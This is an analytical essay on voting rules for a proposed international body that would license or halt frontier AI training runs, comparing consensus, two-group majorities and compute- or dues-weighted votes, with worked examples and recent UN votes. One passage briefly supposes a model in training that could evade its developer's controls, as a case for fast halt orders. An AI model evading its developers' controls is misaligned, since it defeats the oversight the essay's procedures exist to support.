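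In the first case, large training runs are forbidden unless the body licenses them. If all four holders and 20 non-holders vote to license a run, but the other 20 non-holders vote no, the run cannot start. Two holders could also block a licence for a company in a rival holder's territory, even if every non-holder wanted the model.

In the second case, large runs are allowed unless the body halts them. All 40 non-holders and two holders vote for a halt, but the other two holders vote no. The run continues, although 42 of the 44 states want to stop it. Twenty non-holders, perhaps promised cheap access to the model, could also block a halt that all four holders wanted.

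| | Forbidden unless licensed | Allowed unless halted |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal before the body | Grant a licence | Order a halt |
| Result if two holders vote no | The run cannot start | The run continues |
| Result if 20 non-holders vote no | The run cannot start | The run continues |
| Who benefits most from the rule | Non-holders that fear the run | Developers and the states that support them |

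A licensing system can move from the first case to the second. Once the body has granted a licence, withdrawing it requires a new proposal, so if inspectors find a danger halfway through the run, two holders can keep the run going by blocking that proposal. Licences that expire every three months would solve this, because the developer would need both majorities again to continue. However, a developer could then spend heavily on a run and lose permission to finish it.

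The definition of a "large" run creates a similar problem. If it depends on the amount of computation, and developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, more of those models will fall below the limit and avoid licensing. Lowering the limit would take both majorities, so two holders could block the change.

Founders can also schedule a restriction to take effect by default, as the Montreal Protocol's founders did with the 1998 cut in CFCs. An AI treaty could include limits that tighten on fixed dates unless both groups agree to relax them.

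### Ways out of a deadlock

One option is to lower the threshold after a delay, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did after 60 days for some decisions. In the 44-state body, a licence might need the support of 21 non-holders for the first 60 days and 14 after that. This prevents a permanent deadlock, but holders already backed by 14 non-holders would have little reason to compromise, since they could wait. Which group's threshold falls therefore matters as much as the length of the delay.

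Another method is to treat a proposal as approved unless someone objects by a deadline. NATO uses it, as does the GEF between meetings. It saves time on uncontroversial matters but not on disputed ones, and it is risky for small governments that lack the staff to study a technical proposal quickly.

The body could instead require objections from two holders or 20 non-holders. That would be the same two-group majority, except that silence would count as a vote in favour. Small changes in how a body treats silence can matter a great deal. Chelsky notes that a silent director counts as agreeing with the staff when the IMF's chair sums up a discussion, but as abstaining in a formal vote decided by a simple majority of votes cast.

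In WTO trade disputes, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the one that won, agrees to reject it. This rule, called reverse consensus, makes blocking a ruling almost impossible. If an AI body applied it to its inspectors' orders to halt training runs, the states that hold the technology could not overturn an order without the agreement of every other member.

Reverse consensus moves power from the member states to whoever makes the ruling, so states have more reason to fight over appointments. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear new appeals after December 2019. An AI body would face the same danger if it chose its inspectors by consensus or by a double majority.

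A temporary order lets an official or a small panel act first and the member states vote later. For example, a chief inspector could halt a run for 14 days. If the order lapses unless both groups confirm it, two holders can end it by voting no. If the order continues unless both groups lift it, 20 non-holders can keep it in force indefinitely. The body would also need to stop the inspector from reissuing the order every two weeks.

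### Which of these could work within days?

If inspectors discovered that a model still in training could evade its developer's controls, a voting threshold that falls after 60 days would be too slow to help. If it fell after one day, the original threshold would hardly matter. States could approve a halt overnight if none objected, but the state where the developer is based would have a strong reason to object.

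Reverse consensus works as quickly as the people ruling. WTO panels take months because they hear arguments from both sides, whereas inspectors with evidence of an immediate danger could rule within hours. A temporary order is equally fast and leaves the final decision to the states, so it is better for emergencies, but states must trust an official with the power to interrupt a very expensive project on incomplete evidence.

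The states would still need to meet before the order lapsed. The GEF's wait of about six months for a formal vote would be far too long, but an international board can be available all year. The IMF's directors, for example, work full time at its headquarters. In February 1995 they approved a loan to Mexico despite abstentions by several western European directors, since abstentions do not count against a loan.

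Quick votes also weaken the protection that minorities get from long negotiations. The IMF study reports that many developing countries opposed giving the IMF a decision-making council of ministers because they feared that ministers would lack the patience to build consensus and would vote instead.

An emergency could also call for quick permission, for example if a developer needed to train a model to defend against an ongoing attack. A chief inspector could have the power to issue both temporary licences and temporary halts. But there is good reason to let one official halt a run and require more agreement to start one, because a developer can usually resume a paused run, while nobody can be sure of recovering a dangerous model once it has spread.

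## Who would count as a holder of frontier AI, and what would votes be weighted by?

A two-group majority needs a list of the states that hold frontier AI, and weighted voting needs a number for each member. The founders of the Montreal Protocol and the IMF could use trade records and national accounts. Frontier AI has no agreed measure, and the obvious options give very different results.

| Measure | United States | China | Others |
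|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% together |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada and France 1 each |
| Supply of leading AI chips | Designs most of them | Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia | Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them |
| Share of UN dues, 2025–2027 | 22% | 20% | Japan 7%, Germany 6% |

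Frontier AI has no common fund, so the last row shows what states would pay if they shared the costs on the UN scale, as donors to the Multilateral Fund do.

### Weighting votes by computing capacity

The computing shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research collection that tracks AI chips through customs and production data. The United States would gain most from weighting votes by computing power, and its lead is growing. It acquired 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Europe would gain very little. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined seem to have less computing power than one Amazon cluster in Indiana.

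The choice of unit would change the weights. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, partly because it relies on weaker chips. Counting chips instead of computing power would nearly double its weight. Counting data centres would cut the US share to 45 percent, the figure in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*.

States can also hide chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. That implies China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in total, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 million. Customs records would not settle the matter, because they can conflict. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of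 chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

States could exaggerate their computing power just as easily if the body accepts announced projects. The data-graphics site Voronoi credits the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with computing power equal to more than 23 million H100s. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives only 17.1 million for the whole world. The UAE figure probably includes data centres not yet built.

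If votes followed computing power, one member could also limit another's votes by refusing to export chips to it. US export rules announced in January 2026 could give Chinese companies 890,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to TIME. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so these chips would add nearly half to China's estimated 2 million. The United States could prevent that increase by refusing export licences.

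These weights would need constant revision. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate, the chips counted when a body set its weights would make up 40 percent of the total after one year and 1 percent after five. But shares need not change as fast as totals. In May 2025 Epoch AI already estimated the US share of large AI clusters at about three-quarters. The weights are most likely to become outdated when a state starts to catch up, as IMF quotas have lagged behind China's economy.

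### What each weight rewards

Suppose a state has 10 of the world's 100 units of computing power and its votes are proportional to that share. If it doubles its capacity while the others add none, its share rises to 20 of 110 units, or about 18 percent. If every state doubles its capacity, no share changes, but the world has twice as much computing power, which the body may want to limit.

Votes would rarely be the main reason to build computing capacity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put spending on computing clusters by the largest US technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, and those companies are seeking profit. The incentive matters more when the body is trying to reduce capacity. If the state in the example shuts down half its chips, its share drops from 10 to 5.3 percent, so complying reduces its influence over later decisions. The Montreal Protocol's original consumption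 test would likewise have penalised states for giving up CFCs.

The body could base the weights on each state's computing capacity on a fixed past date. States would then gain no votes by adding chips, but those that caught up later would have too few votes. The body could instead count only chips that inspectors can examine, so states would gain votes by allowing inspections as well as by building more.

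Weighting votes by payments avoids the problem, because a state gains votes by paying for inspectors or safety research and gains none by building. This works only if the payments do not depend on computing capacity. If each state paid a fixed sum per chip, states with more chips would again get more votes. It also fails if the common fund buys chips. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), votes depend on each country's investment in a joint project, and that money would fund training runs several times larger than would otherwise take place.

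On the UN scale, China would have twice the weight that its computing capacity gives it, rich non-holders such as Japan would also gain, and the United States would lose the most. Voluntary payments would be easier to exploit, because a wealthy state could cheaply buy a large share of the votes or pay its allies' contributions. In a fund that raises $1 billion a year, 1 percent of contributions is $10 million, while 1 percent of the almost $1 trillion that companies and governments are spending on data centres in 2026 is about $10 billion.

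Fixed dues based on national income would prevent this, although generous donors would get nothing for paying extra. The body could also count only the last five years of payments, which would stop early donors from keeping an advantage indefinitely, as they do at the GEF. Payments on these terms are a better weight than computing capacity for a body that may need to restrict training, but they measure wealth rather than possession of the technology.

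### Where the leading developers are

The holders could be the states where the leading developers have their headquarters. The Next Web (2026) reports that US companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, up from 15 the year before. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* gives 31 for China and lists the few models from other countries. The largest models are even more concentrated in these two countries. Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models.

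A strict list of holders would therefore include only two states. If a decision needed a majority among holders as well as among non-holders, each of the two could veto it, because both would have to vote in favor to make a majority of holders.

Where a company is headquartered can also depend on the definition. Google DeepMind is based in London but its parent company is in California, so Britain would count as a holder only if the rule used the laboratory's address rather than the owner's. A company could also move its headquarters to a state more likely to vote in its favour. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a proposal from a US think tank, would give states votes according to how many qualifying companies they have, so a state could gain votes if one of its companies split in two.

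### Thresholds for computation and capability

A more exact list would include only states whose developers have trained a model above a compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments adopted 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the level above which a training run gets closer scrutiny. Governments use computation as a proxy for capability because they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. They intend to raise the threshold over time.

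The proxy is getting less reliable as training improves. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A state with unusually efficient developers could therefore stay below the threshold, intentionally or not, while another could qualify as a holder by paying for one very large run, even if the resulting model was mediocre.

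Testing capability directly avoids both problems, but a fixed standard soon lets in too many states. SCSP gave the UAE as an example of a state that should qualify and mentioned its 2023 Falcon model, which is far behind current models. A relative standard lasts longer. For example, a state could count as a holder if one of its developers has a model at least as capable as the best in the world a year earlier.

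Whether China counts as a holder would depend on the length of that window. The best US model led its nearest Chinese rival by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag at several months or more, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it may reach nine months. China would qualify under a 12-month window but might not under a six-month one. The longer window is better, because a model nine months behind the leader can still be dangerous, and a body that treated China as a non-holder would have little chance of limiting Chinese training runs.

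Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. American companies already use them widely, and much of that use is hard to track, according to a joint report published by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The models often run on US-made chips too, as Bresnick (2026) describes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

Open-weight models make non-holders less dependent on holders. A government with enough chips can keep running a downloaded model even if the developer objects. But the government still cannot produce the next model, so downloading one should not make its state a holder. Any test of holder status would have to include a check of training records, because a state could otherwise make small changes to a downloaded model and present it as its own.

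The congressional report argues that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. Its sponsors favour stronger measures against China, but even if the claim is correct, it is a poor reason to leave China off the list, because copying a capability does not make the resulting model less dangerous.

### States that supply the chips

A list based on leading models would give little or no place to Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, yet every frontier developer needs them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* adds Japan, Germany and South Korea to the countries whose companies have a decisive advantage in chipmaking. Belfield notes that many steps in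 the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Chip production is hard to fake, and it changes slowly because factories take years to build. But it is almost impossible to turn into voting weights. If one company makes all the chipmaking machines and another makes all the chips, either can stop production, like a member of a body that requires unanimity, and nobody can say what fraction of the total each controls.

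If the four suppliers (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) counted as holders alongside the United States and China, they would have four of the six votes. They could then approve a training run on behalf of the holders against the wishes of both states that build frontier models, and they would have a commercial reason to do so, since larger runs need more chips. A better arrangement would keep the suppliers out of the holder group but require their consent to any decision that restricts chip sales.

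Taiwan is a further difficulty because China would not accept it as a state. Forethought's proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make Chinese participation more likely. The WTO admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and an AI body could use a similar designation.

South Korea's standing depends on the measure. It ranked third in notable AI models in 2025, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating there.

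### States that host other countries' data centres

A single training run can involve a developer in one state, chips that belong to a company in another, and a data centre in a third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since customers can rent it remotely. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

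The UAE is the most important case. It ranks with the United States at the top of Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's list of competitive places to build data centres, mainly because projects there move quickly. If an American company builds a cluster in the UAE, the UAE can cut off the power, the company decides who may use the chips, and the US government can refuse to license more chips.

If every state that hosts AI clusters counted as a holder, a leading state could add allies to the group by having its companies build a few clusters in their countries. The body should therefore assign each model to the state that can legally control its developer. Host states would vote as non-holders but would still have to admit inspectors and enforce a halt, since they can physically stop the machines.

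### The European Union

The EU could join as one member, as 27, or as both. Treaties such as the Montreal Protocol let it cast as many votes as it has member states that are party to the treaty, provided those states do not vote separately. This works in a count of states but not in a small group of holders, where 27 European votes would outvote the United States and China.

One solution is to let the EU's 27 member states vote separately as non-holders until a European developer reaches the frontier. The EU would then have to either join the holders as a bloc with one vote, giving up its other 26, or let only the developer's home state join them while the rest remained non-holders. Pooling gains Europe little if votes follow computing capacity, because combining the 27 shares does not increase their total. Wherever each member has an equal vote, pooling would leave Europe with one vote instead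 of 27.

### Companies that hold what states vote on

Governments would vote, but companies have the models and most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. SCSP would give large AI companies votes. Forethought would let companies invest in the joint project but let only countries vote.

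Supporters of company votes can argue that giving developers a formal role makes a body more likely to understand the technology and secure cooperation. But company votes would mostly strengthen the United States, which would have its companies' votes as well as its own. They would also let a developer vote on its own licence. Companies can supply evidence and answer objections without voting, and the body could exclude them from the final discussion of their own runs.

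A state's vote is useful only if the state can make its companies obey the result. Membership should therefore require each holder to have a national law that lets it stop a training run when the body orders a halt.

### Moving a state from one group to the other

China is still an Article 5 (developing-country) party under the Montreal Protocol, although it has become a leading producer of the chemicals that the treaty controls. This is possible because the qualifying test limits only consumption, to 0.3 kilograms per person a year, adjusted for ozone damage. A country of 1.4 billion people could therefore consume 420,000 tonnes a year, and it could also produce any amount for export. The treaty has no rule that moves a country out of the developing group because its industry has grown.

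China also has little reason to ask to leave the Article 5 group, since it would lose funding and later deadlines. The Kigali Amendment partly solved this by splitting the Article 5 parties into two sets with different timetables for HFCs. China had to freeze its consumption from 2024 and India from 2028, but both stayed in the same voting group. An AI body could separate votes from benefits from the start, so that a state that became a holder would not immediately lose cheap access to models or help with safety testing.

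Misclassifying one state has little effect on the vote in a group of about 150, but a much larger effect among the holders of frontier AI. Two holders would each have a veto, but they would lose it if a third joined, because any two could then outvote the other. The United States and China would therefore fight hard over admitting a third member, especially one close to either of them.

For that reason the holders should not decide who joins them. A technical panel could apply a published test every year, and its finding could take effect automatically unless majorities in both groups rejected it. A state might enter when one of its developers matched the world's best model of a year earlier, and leave only after three years without such a model. This delay would stop states near the threshold from changing groups every year. A change of group should apply only to proposals submitted afterwards,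 so that nobody can rearrange the groups to win a vote already under way.

Some states may prefer to stay out of the holder group, because holders would face more inspections. A developer could help its government avoid that status by keeping its best model private, so the panel would need access to unreleased models as well as those on sale.

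## Who would control frontier AI decisions under each rule?

To make the rules easier to compare, this section applies each one to the same decisions in a hypothetical body of 25 members, five of which hold frontier AI. Holder A has 50 percent of the members' combined computing capacity, B has 22 percent, and C, D and E have 6 percent each. The 20 non-holders have 0.5 percent each. Where a rule uses weights, a member's voting weight is its share of computing capacity. No member abstains.

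| Rule | What a proposal needs | Main ways to block it | A coalition that can pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two-thirds | 17 states | Any nine states | 17 non-holders |
| Two-group majority | 17 states, including three holders and 11 non-holders | Any three holders; any nine states | C, D, E and 14 non-holders |
| GEF rule | 15 states with 60% of the weight | A alone; any 11 states; B, C, D, E and one non-holder | A and all 20 non-holders |
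| Weighted voting, simple majority | More than 50% of the weight | A alone | A and one non-holder |
| Weighted voting, 85 percent | 85% of the weight | A alone; B alone; C, D and E together | The five holders |
| 85 percent plus three-fifths of members | 15 states with 85% of the weight | A alone; B alone; C, D and E together; any 11 states | The five holders and ten non-holders |

### Where each rule puts control

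One vote per state gives control to the non-holders. Seventeen of them can pass a proposal against all five holders, which have 90 percent of the computing capacity. The holders can block a proposal only if at least four non-holders join them.

The two-group majority uses the Montreal Protocol's thresholds. Even if all five holders vote in favour, a proposal needs 12 non-holders to reach two-thirds, so the separate requirement for a majority of non-holders, which is 11, adds nothing here. Nine non-holders can therefore block a proposal, while blocking it would take ten if the group majority were the only requirement.

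The requirement for three holders matters much more. It stops non-holders from acting alone, but it does not protect A and B, because C, D and E alone are a majority of the holders. Together, A and B have 72 percent of the computing capacity, yet they can block a proposal only if a third holder or seven non-holders join them.

Under the GEF's rule, A has a veto because the other 24 states have only 50 percent of the weight. B has no veto, since the others have 78 percent. Eleven non-holders can also block a proposal, because only 14 states would be left to support it. A and all 20 non-holders together have exactly 60 percent of the weight, so they can outvote the other four holders, but only if every non-holder agrees.

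Weighted voting with an 85 percent threshold gives A and B a veto each. C, D and E can block a proposal together, but the 20 non-holders cannot, because they have only 10 percent of the weight. Even if one of the small holders joined them, 19 of the 20 non-holders would have to vote no to block it.

Basic votes like the IMF's would not change this. Let x be the share of all votes that the body divides equally among its 25 members. The non-holders receive 80 percent of these basic votes and 10 percent of the rest:

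Non-holders' share = 0.10(1 − x) + 0.80x = 0.10 + 0.70x

If basic votes make up 5.502 percent of the total, as they do at the IMF, the 20 non-holders have 13.9 percent of the votes. They need more than 15 percent to block a proposal, which they reach together once basic votes exceed 7.1 percent of the total, but at that level all 20 must vote the same way. For 11 of them to be able to block a proposal, basic votes would have to exceed 24.7 percent of the total, and A and B would still have their vetoes.

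Adding the IMF's requirement that three-fifths of members approve a proposal lets 11 non-holders block it without changing the voting weights. This is far simpler than raising basic votes, but non-holders still cannot pass anything that A or B opposes.

### Five decisions about frontier AI

The table below applies four of the rules to five proposals. The votes are invented, but each reflects a plausible conflict of interest.

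| Proposal | In favour | States | Voting weight | One vote per state | Two-group majority | GEF rule | 85% of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License a large training run | All five holders and nine non-holders | 14 | 94.5% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Halt a run in A | Everyone except A | 24 | 50% | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Let a developer in B publish a model | B, C and all non-holders | 22 | 38% | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
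| Make holders share access | C, D, E and all non-holders | 23 | 28% | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Admit a new holder | A and all non-holders | 21 | 60% | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

If the 85 percent rule also required three-fifths of the members, the licence would fail too, and none of the five proposals would pass.

Eleven non-holders can block a licence for a training run under every rule in the table except weighted voting at 85 percent. Non-holders that fear large runs and want a say in them should therefore insist on a rule that includes a count of states.

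The rules also differ in whether one holder can block another. Under weighted voting at 85 percent, A and B can each refuse a licence to the other's developers. Under the GEF's rule, A can block any run in B, but B needs enough other members on its side to block a run in A. Under a two-group majority, neither can block the other's run alone.

**Ordering a halt.** If runs are legal unless the body stops them, the same veto lets runs continue instead of blocking them. Under the GEF's rule, A can protect its own developers from a halt that all 24 other members want, but B cannot do the same for its developers. Weighted voting at 85 percent gives both states this power.

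One remedy is to leave a state out of the count in votes about runs on its territory. The GEF's rule would then require 30 units of weight, which is 60 percent of the remaining 50. B, C and four non-holders together have that much, although the halt would also still need the support of 60 percent of the states. Leaving A out would change almost nothing under the two-group majority, because a halt needs three of the other four holders either way. Under the 85 percent rule, B could still block the halt on its own, perhaps in exchange for A's help when the body considers one of B's runs.

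**Releasing a model's weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that developers set through training, unrelated to voting weights. If a developer publishes them, non-holders gain a model they could not build, which may make them more willing to accept the risks. China made a similar offer in its "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026, which calls for more open-source cooperation to give developing countries access to frontier AI (Mills 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

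With one vote per state, 20 non-holders and two holders can approve the release even if A, D and E think the model is dangerous. The two-group majority would block the release because three holders object. Since nobody can recall the copies after a release, the body has good reason to require broader agreement for publishing a model than for training it.

The default outcome also matters. If developers may publish unless the body forbids it, A, D and E would have to pass a ban to stop them, and their three votes are far too few under any of the four rules.

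**Sharing access.** Suppose a proposal required each holder to set aside 5 percent of its computing capacity for non-holders. The 20 non-holders would share 4.5 units, increasing their available capacity by 45 percent. A and B would provide 80 percent of those units. C, D and E might support the plan because they would give up only 0.3 units each, and their votes would be enough for a two-group majority.

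But A and B could refuse to comply, as rich countries did when they refused to pay into the UN Capital Development Fund. The two-group majority guarantees the consent of three holders, which may not include the ones with most of the chips. The GEF's rule is therefore more realistic for decisions that require holders to provide something, even though it gives A a veto.

**Admitting a new holder.** Under the weighted rules, a non-holder gains votes as it builds computing capacity, so no vote on its status is needed. Under the two-group majority, admitting a sixth holder raises the number of holders needed to pass a proposal from three to four, so C, D and E can no longer pass one over the objections of A and B. Blocking a proposal still takes three holders. With a seventh holder, passing and blocking would each take four.

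Members would judge a candidate partly by these effects, not only by its technology, which is another reason to let a technical panel decide who counts as a holder.

### What happens with real computing shares

The shares of 50 percent for A and 22 percent for B are invented. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 72 percent of the computing power acquired since 2022 and China about 10 percent. A test using these figures would assign 72 percent to A, 10 percent to B, 4 percent each to C, D and E, and 0.3 percent to each non-holder.

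The results in the table of five decisions stay the same, but A becomes much stronger under the GEF's rule because it meets the 60 percent threshold on its own. It needs only 14 other states to pass a proposal, and all 14 can be non-holders. If the body decided by a simple majority of computing power, A could pass proposals alone.

B loses its veto under the 85 percent rule, since the others hold 90 percent of the vote. They could license a run in A or halt a run in B against B's wishes.

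| Weights | A | B | Who can block on weight alone at 60% | Who has a veto at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented shares | 50% | 22% | A | A and B |
| Computing power | 72% | 10% | A | A |
| UN dues | 22% | 20% | A and B together, but neither alone | A and B |

B's veto also depends on how the body measures computing. If the body counted chips instead of computing power, China's share would be about 18 percent and it would regain the veto. Smuggling makes the size of China's stock uncertain. On Epoch AI's highest estimate, China would have about 14 percent of computing power, just below the 15 percent needed for a veto. If China also bought all the H200 chips that US export rules could allow, its share would reach about 17 percent, enough for a veto.

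An American decision on export licences could therefore determine whether China can block an international body's decisions. China would be unwise to accept a veto that depended on American licensing. If the treaty's drafters want China to have a veto, the treaty should give it one by name.

Weighting votes by payments gives a very different balance. If A and B had the American and Chinese shares of UN dues, neither would have a veto under the GEF's rule. The other 24 members would hold 78 percent of the weight and could halt a run in A. But if the threshold were 85 percent, A and B would each still have a veto.

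Computing shares have no effect under one vote per state or the two-group majority. Control under the two-group majority depends on which states are listed as holders. If C, D and E moved to the non-holders' group, A and B would each have a veto.

### Pressure on C, D and E

In the two-group majority, C, D and E often decide how the holders' group votes. If A and B disagree, the side with two of the three small holders wins the group. If A and B agree, they need only one of the three, whether they want to pass a proposal or block it. If C, D and E, which together have 18 percent of the computing capacity, always vote together, they decide the group's vote however A and B vote.

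A and B would have strong reasons to break up such an alliance. A could, for example, offer C investment in data centres, or threaten to restrict C's chip purchases or military support. A would need the support of only two small holders to block a proposal that B and the non-holders wanted.

Buying opposition from non-holders could take even less computing capacity. Nine states can block a proposal, so A needs eight non-holders if no other holder helps. Doubling the capacity of eight non-holders would take 4 units, or 8 percent of A's capacity, while doubling that of C and D would take 12 units. A cannot buy approval from non-holders this way, because a proposal needs the support of three holders however many non-holders agree.

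Recent UN votes suggest that American allies do not always vote with the United States. In February 2025, the United States voted against a Ukrainian resolution on the war with Russia, while Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Canada voted for it. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Unmoved by U.S. Pressure, Asian States Support Ukraine’s UNGA Resolution* covers this vote. A year later, the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted no with the United States, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

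Military AI produced a similar split. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a resolution in 2024 but opposed a similar one the next time, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology". Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the second resolution.

The allies risked little with these votes, because none of the resolutions could stop a company's project or force a government to open its data centres. A vote to halt an American training run would probably bring much more pressure on them. The allies might also share the American interest. United Nations records show that France, which has its own nuclear weapons, voted with the United States and Russia against a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which the Assembly passed 118 to 9. C, D and E could likewise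 side with A without being threatened if they expected the same restriction to apply to their own developers.

A secret ballot would make it harder for A to check whether C had kept a promise, but C's parliament and public would not know how their government had voted either. The body could instead publish the votes after a delay. This would weaken threats tied to an urgent decision and still let citizens judge their government later. A delay would help less against a powerful ally with good intelligence services.

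Requiring four of the five holders to agree would make approval harder for A to secure, since A would need three others instead of two. It would also make blocking easier, because any two holders could do it. A group of nine holders deciding by simple majority would avoid this trade-off, because approving and blocking would each take five votes, so A would need four allies for either. Frontier AI has too few real holders for a group that large, unless the body also counts states whose developers are well behind the leaders.

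### The UN committee vote of November 2026

States divided less neatly in a real vote on AI than in the invented body. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian news reports give 42 abstentions but the same numbers for and against, so the difference does not affect the calculations below.

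The draft supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI, and gives the UN a central role in coordinating discussion of non-military AI. It also calls for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

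The next table compares this vote with the one on the scientific panel, using Epoch AI's computing shares as weights. The six-holder list contains every state with a notable AI model in 2025: the United States, China, South Korea, Britain, Canada and France.

| Rule | Scientific panel: 117 to 2 | Russian draft: 79 to 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes for and against | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes for and against | Passes | Fails, 12 votes short |
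| Two-group majority, six holders | Probably passes | Fails |
| Two-group majority, only the United States and China as holders | Fails | Fails |
| GEF rule | Fails on computing power alone | Fails on both counts |
| 85 percent of computing power | Fails | Fails |

The Russian draft won 79 of the 136 votes for and against, or 58 percent, but a two-thirds majority would have required 91. Under the GEF's rule, 116 of the UN's 193 members would have to vote yes. The panel had 117 yes votes, enough to meet this requirement, but the Russian draft fell short. Both would have failed the vote weighted by computing power, because the United States voted against them and the rest of the world has only about 28 percent of that power.

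On the six-holder list, the Russian draft would also have failed among the holders. China supported it, while the United States, Britain, Canada and the European Union, which includes France, all objected. Even if South Korea voted yes, only two of the six holders would have supported it. Among non-holders that voted yes or no, about 60 percent were in favour, so the draft would have passed in that group.

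Yet states without AI voted on both sides, so the main division was not between them and the states that have it. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту* (Говорит Москва) lists China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar among the supporters. More than 50 non-holders, including Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay, voted no. In several rows of the decision table, all 20 non-holders vote together. The November vote suggests that this would be unusual, at least when a leading holder and a group of its allies back one side.

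Under one vote per state, non-holders have less power to pass proposals when they are divided, but they can still block them. If the 20 non-holders split 12 to 8, the 12 need all five holders to reach the 17 votes needed to pass a proposal, while the eight need only one more state to block it.

The states' explanations also make the vote a poor guide to what they would decide about a training run. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said some opponents disliked the priority the draft gave to aid for developing countries and its concern about a few states and companies controlling the technology. The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies, and the EU said it tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.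 Mexico voted yes but asked the UN to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part fully in the next Global Dialogue. Sponsors of a future text might win over such states by paying for them to attend. If all 47 abstaining states had voted yes, the draft would have had 126 votes, enough to reach two-thirds of those voting and to pass the GEF's count of states. It would still have failed under every rule in the table that counts the holders separately or weights votes by computing power.

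## Which voting rules have AI bodies adopted or proposed?

A signed treaty sets the voting rule for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Each member has one vote, whatever technology it has and however much it pays. According to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras, Article 7 requires the organisation's Council to seek consensus. If the members cannot agree "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of those present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend.

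The rule resembles the one for the Multilateral Fund's committee but does not require separate majorities, so the vote of a state that holds frontier AI counts the same as the vote of a state with no data centres.

### How few votes are enough in Shanghai

If all 29 states that signed the treaty in July 2026 become members, 20 must attend. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so the smallest winning vote is 14, which is less than half the membership. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but that is only 65 percent of 20. Because the rule requires two-thirds of a two-thirds quorum, the minimum stays close to four-ninths of the membership, or 44 percent, however many states join.

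By November the organisation had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes. The table assumes that nobody abstains.

| Members | Must attend | Votes needed if only that many attend | Votes needed if all attend | No votes that block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

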